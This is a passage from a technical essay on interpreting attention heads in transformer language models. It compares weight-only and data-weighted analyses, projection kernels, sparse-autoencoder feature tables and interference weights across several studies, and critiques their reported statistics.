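The argument is weaker for the query variance. Suppose every query extends 2 units along the query direction, σ is 3, and two keys extend 0 and 1 units along the key direction. The scores are 0 and 6, so the head attends much more to the second key. But the query variance v_q is 0 because the queries are all the same along this direction, so the formula gives this pair of directions no importance. A constant part of the query acts like the query biases that account for much of GPT-2's attention to the first position. For attention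 scores, it therefore makes sense to subtract the average from the keys but not from the queries.

Without an input, the sign of an effect can be undefined. Reversing both the query direction and the key direction in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged, so we can't tell from the matrix whether a token along the key direction gains or loses attention. That depends on whether the queries are positive or negative along the query direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which splits weight matrices into simpler learned pieces called subcomponents, has the same problem when it measures how strongly a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact. Its "static" measure takes the missing signs from the subcomponents' average activity on real text.

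A matrix may also be simple to describe for some inputs but not for others. In a toy model, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a few singular directions account for an attention score only when the two tokens contain features relevant to the head.

### A matrix that copies without looking like it

In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, inspecting a weight matrix alone gave a different impression from applying it to real inputs. The model has three layers with eight heads each and takes vectors of 40 numbers as input instead of tokens. In each sequence, the next vector is c times the last one plus a fixed vector d, and the model has to predict it without being given c or d. An embedding matrix maps the 40 numbers to a 128-dimensional residual stream.

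All but one of the heads in layer 0 attend mainly to the previous vector. If they copy it, the sum of their OV matrices should resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, but a plot of the sum doesn't look like one. The researchers also applied the OV matrices to residual-stream vectors and plotted each entry of the output against the same entry of the input. The points lay close to a line through zero with a slope between 2.1 and 2.5, and the fit had an R² of about 0.83, where 1 would be perfect copying up to scale. For random vectors, the average R² was 0.598.

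The layer therefore copies the model's own vectors better than arbitrary ones. A matrix that perfectly copied the embedding space, the 40 dimensions that the embedding matrix can reach, and ignored everything else would have an R² of 1 on embeddings and about 40/128, or 0.31, on random vectors. The measured gap is much smaller. A matrix with no tendency to copy would score near zero, so random vectors would also have revealed the copying, though they make it look weaker. The contrary impression came from looking at a plot.

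The researchers' explanation is that the heads copy within the embedding space while also writing other information outside it. In support, they report that 84.15% of the information that the layer-0 OV circuits move lies outside the embedding space. But this figure is the length of the part of the output outside that space divided by the length of the whole output. The outside has 88 of the 128 dimensions, so a random vector would give √(88/128), or about 83%. The reported figure is close to what we would expect by chance, so it provides no evidence that the heads write disproportionately outside the embedding space.

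It also fits poorly with the R² of 0.83. If the inputs lay entirely in the embedding space, copying them that well would leave at most about √0.17, or 41%, of the output's length outside it. Both results can hold only if the inputs already lie partly outside that space, which is possible because the model adds position vectors. Some of the 84% may then be copied from the inputs.

Reading the matrix without an input worked better in the last layer. There, the QK matrices do resemble the identity, which suggests that the heads attend to vectors similar to the current one. The researchers replaced the QK matrices of five heads with projections onto random 64-dimensional subspaces, the closest a head of this size can come to the identity. The model's error stayed at 0.0001. The researchers don't report the error with an unrelated matrix in the same place, so we can't tell how much accuracy depends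 on these heads attending correctly.

### Comparing heads with and without data

The question of how to weight directions also arises when comparing two heads. In the second layer of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, several heads attend to the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* measured the similarity of these heads in two ways to find out whether they carry the same information.

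The raw version takes the cosine similarity of two heads' OV matrices, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. By this measure, most pairs of heads were about as similar as random matrices. The exception was the pair of L1H1, the strongest previous-token head, and L1H2, which were more similar to each other.

The weighted version scales each input direction by how much real data vary along it, then compares what the heads read and what they write separately. For writing, it compares the matrices

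W C Wᵀ,

where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The trace of this matrix is the average squared output from the formula above, with the average input removed. The heads' reading directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices with the same weighting, or slightly less. Their writing directions overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. L1H1 and L1H2 no longer stood out for reading, and they wrote to quite different directions. The researchers call these effects very weak.

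We can't conclude from the raw and weighted comparisons that L1H1 and L1H2 change from similar to different when data is included, because the two comparisons measure different things. The raw comparison covers whole matrices, including how each head pairs its inputs with its outputs, while the weighted comparison treats inputs and outputs separately. Their baselines also differ. Two random OV matrices have an average cosine similarity of zero, but two random reading matrices of this size, before weighting, average 0.143 because their diagonals can't be negative. To isolate the effect of the data, we would need the reading and writing comparisons without weighting, and the paper gives only the random baseline for those.

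C can also be calculated from only the inputs relevant to a particular behaviour. For a second behaviour, in which heads attend to punctuation and line breaks, the researchers used only the 16% of tokens where the relevant key subcomponent mattered. With the same weights but this smaller set of inputs, the heads still read from fairly different directions, but they wrote to somewhat more similar directions than random matrices would.

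### Overlap without magnitudes

The projection kernel leaves out both the data and the singular values. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* applies it to the 64-dimensional subspaces that a GPT-2 Small head can read from or write to. If U and V are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, the kernel is

‖Uᵀ V‖² = Σ cos² θ_i,

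where the θ_i are the 64 principal angles between the subspaces. It is 64 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random subspaces score 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1.

In the example with W = diag(3, 1), this approach would weight both directions equally, whereas the plain norm weighted them 9 to 1 and including the data changed the ratio to 0.9 to 4. Equal weighting prevents a few large singular values from dominating the result. The study identifies such dominance as a weakness of the older composition score, which Elhage and colleagues used to find K-composition. But equal weighting also gives full weight to directions that the head barely amplifies or that never occur in the data.

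To compare the two measures, the researchers ranked pairs of heads by how well the earlier head's output matched the later head's query, key or value weights. They then checked whether the top pairs contained the 36 heads in GPT-2 Small with labels based mainly on the sentences about John and Mary. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads have labels:

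| Later head's weights | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Key | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Value | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The kernel did clearly better for queries and keys. For values it was close to chance, and two other similarity measures did better, at 0.409 and 0.428. The kernel also had the highest average in two other small models. But the labels come mostly from one task, and a measure could find real connections that this task doesn't use.

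The kernel shows where heads could communicate but not what they communicate. It identified L4H7 as a hub whose output directions many later heads can read. The researchers learned what L4H7 does by running the model, and found that it attends mostly to its own position. They also listed the tokens whose unembedding vectors are closest to each head's output directions. L10H6's list has many words about politics, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the head makes such words more likely, and statistics from ordinary text didn't lead to a clear interpretation.

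### Features in place of tokens

The features learned by sparse autoencoders, the networks that helped identify L3H0's function, can also be used as input. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream, and the full set is called a dictionary. A feature might represent a token, but it might also represent "the previous token was a title" or "this is the correct answer", neither of which has a row in an embedding matrix.

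Kamath and colleagues use this to explain attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Suppose the vector at the attending position is

x = Σ a_i f_i + r,

where f_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is how active it is, and r contains a constant bias and whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Write the vector at the other position in the same way, with activities b_j and remainder s. The attention score then becomes

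Σ a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms involving r or s.

The part in brackets depends only on the weights and the dictionary, so it forms a QK table with a row and a column for each feature instead of each token. The activities come from running the model on a prompt, and they determine which entries count. (If the model normalizes its inputs, the features first have to pass through a linear approximation of that step.)

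Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Some of the heads responsible attend to "Sally" because it carries a feature for names of aunts and uncles. Removing that feature from the keys of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads stopped the model from copying "Sally", and it predicted common names for aunts instead. An earlier head has to add the information that Sally is an aunt, because the token alone doesn't contain it. A feature can represent the result without anyone first working out which heads were involved.

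The clearest example of a match between different concepts comes from asking the model whether a banana is a given colour. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two agree, and others when they disagree. The "yellow" and "banana" features together raise the attention score in the first group and lower it in the second, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. When the question was whether a banana is yellow, weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

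In this case, a reading without features supported the same conclusion. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in the heads that detect agreement and negative in the others. For L1H5, by contrast, the eigenvalue count couldn't distinguish avoidance from matching.

### What the tokens hide

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for browsing heads with a dictionary of ten million features. One example is a head that does "fuzzy" induction in verse. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. A score based on repeated tokens doesn't detect this.

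With features as the input, the pattern is ordinary induction. The query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head matches the sound just before the line break, as a standard induction head matches the preceding token. The OV side does literal copying, reading a feature for "this is a line break" and writing one that promotes a line break. So using features instead of tokens changes the explanation of where this head attends but hardly changes that of what it writes.

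Another head shows that the token at a position can be misleading. It was tested on sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them was foreign. In 98% of 185 cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights create this preference. In the residual stream, vectors for a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of +0.17, after subtracting averages. After the head's query and key matrices were applied, the similarity was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere.

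On ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which no table of tokens would explain. The text was about Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a". The largest contribution to the score came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so the head attended more to "a" when the country was not Zambia.

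### Gaps in the dictionary

A feature table describes only the part of the head's input that the dictionary captures. The remainder r keeps the sum exact, but it has no interpretation and can contain the part of the input that matters. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to options carrying a "correct answer" feature. They couldn't fully trace how the model had worked out which option was correct, because much of the input from other tokens was in the error terms.

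Features that work well on individual examples may also fail to reveal a general rule. The tokenizer of Claude 3.5 Haiku splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. The features on particular examples suggested that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

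The size of the dictionary is also a choice. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trained dictionaries of different sizes on the MLP layers of its model. In a dictionary of about 4,000 features, 57% of the active features had more than one close match in a dictionary eight times as large. So one row of a feature table could become several rows with a larger dictionary, even though the head's weights are the same.

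### Large weights between unrelated things

Even with a perfect dictionary, most pairs of features in the table may never be active at the same time, and the weights don't show this. One of the heads that Luger and colleagues studied selects relevant content in multiple-choice questions, reviews and dialogues, using different features for each. Its multiple-choice query feature was never active together with its sentiment key feature, so the entry for that pair has no effect on the model's behaviour, however large it is.

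*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) depends more heavily on this assumption. It reads scores between features directly from the QK weights, applies softmax to them, and classifies some features as "key hubs" if they receive a lot of attention from their strongest queries. In a real text, the competing keys are the text's positions, each with its own mixture of features. A feature classified as a hub might never compete with those keys, or might never appear alongside the queries that attend to it most.

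Large entries between unrelated items are hard to avoid because the model has far more features to represent than the residual stream has dimensions. In 256 dimensions, at most 256 directions can be mutually perpendicular. With 4,096 directions, the typical (root mean square) cosine similarity between two of them is at least 0.06. Every matrix that reads one feature therefore also picks up a little of many others. Researchers call the resulting connections interference when they are useless or harmful to the model.

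In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this in a one-layer model with 256 dimensions, a 4,096-token vocabulary, and no normalization. They rewrote its 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, including full QK and OV tables for its four heads. For each connection, they measured how much it changes the model's predictions and whether removing it lowers or raises the loss.

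The largest connection from the token "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. This largest entry in the row is an accident of compression, even though the embedding is the exact input and no LayerNorm intervenes. The connection bypasses the attention heads, but large entries in raw-embedding tables for attention weights could mislead in the same way.

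For an entry w in an OV table, the researchers' estimate of its effect on predictions is

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p),

where s is the attention that the head gives to the source token and p is the probability of the target token. This extends the idea behind S. The average of s² measures how much the entry's input is used, and p(1 − p) reduces the score if the model is already nearly certain that the target will or won't come next.

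Helpful and harmful connections appeared at every size, so a list of the largest entries can include both. Ranking by estimated effect worked better. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most influential connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the ranking.

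Large entries can also be misleading when their effects cancel out. One feature in this model is active on line breaks, but its largest positive inputs come directly from position vectors. Position information also reaches the feature through the attention heads, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two contributions nearly sum to a constant. A researcher who looked only at the direct connections would conclude that the feature tracks position.

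Size is sometimes a good guide to which connections are helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest connections were helpful ones that promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But even after filtering, tens of millions of connections remained in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would give a sparser description, so their results don't establish how much interference any particular head in a larger model has.

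### Using what earlier layers wrote

An analysis can keep the head's own directions and still use real inputs without training a dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds query and key features from differences between covariance matrices. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single prompt and splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. It projects each output onto each singular direction of W_QK, then removes the most important pieces until the head stops attending to the chosen token.

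Because the pieces come from what the model wrote on that prompt, a strong direction that nothing uses is never selected. However, the result explains only one instance of attention, not the whole vocabulary. Most of the selected signals used a single singular direction. Another language model then wrote a short description of each signal, which passed if it fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. Descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing shows that a description captures some consistent pattern, but not that it fully accounts for what the head reads.
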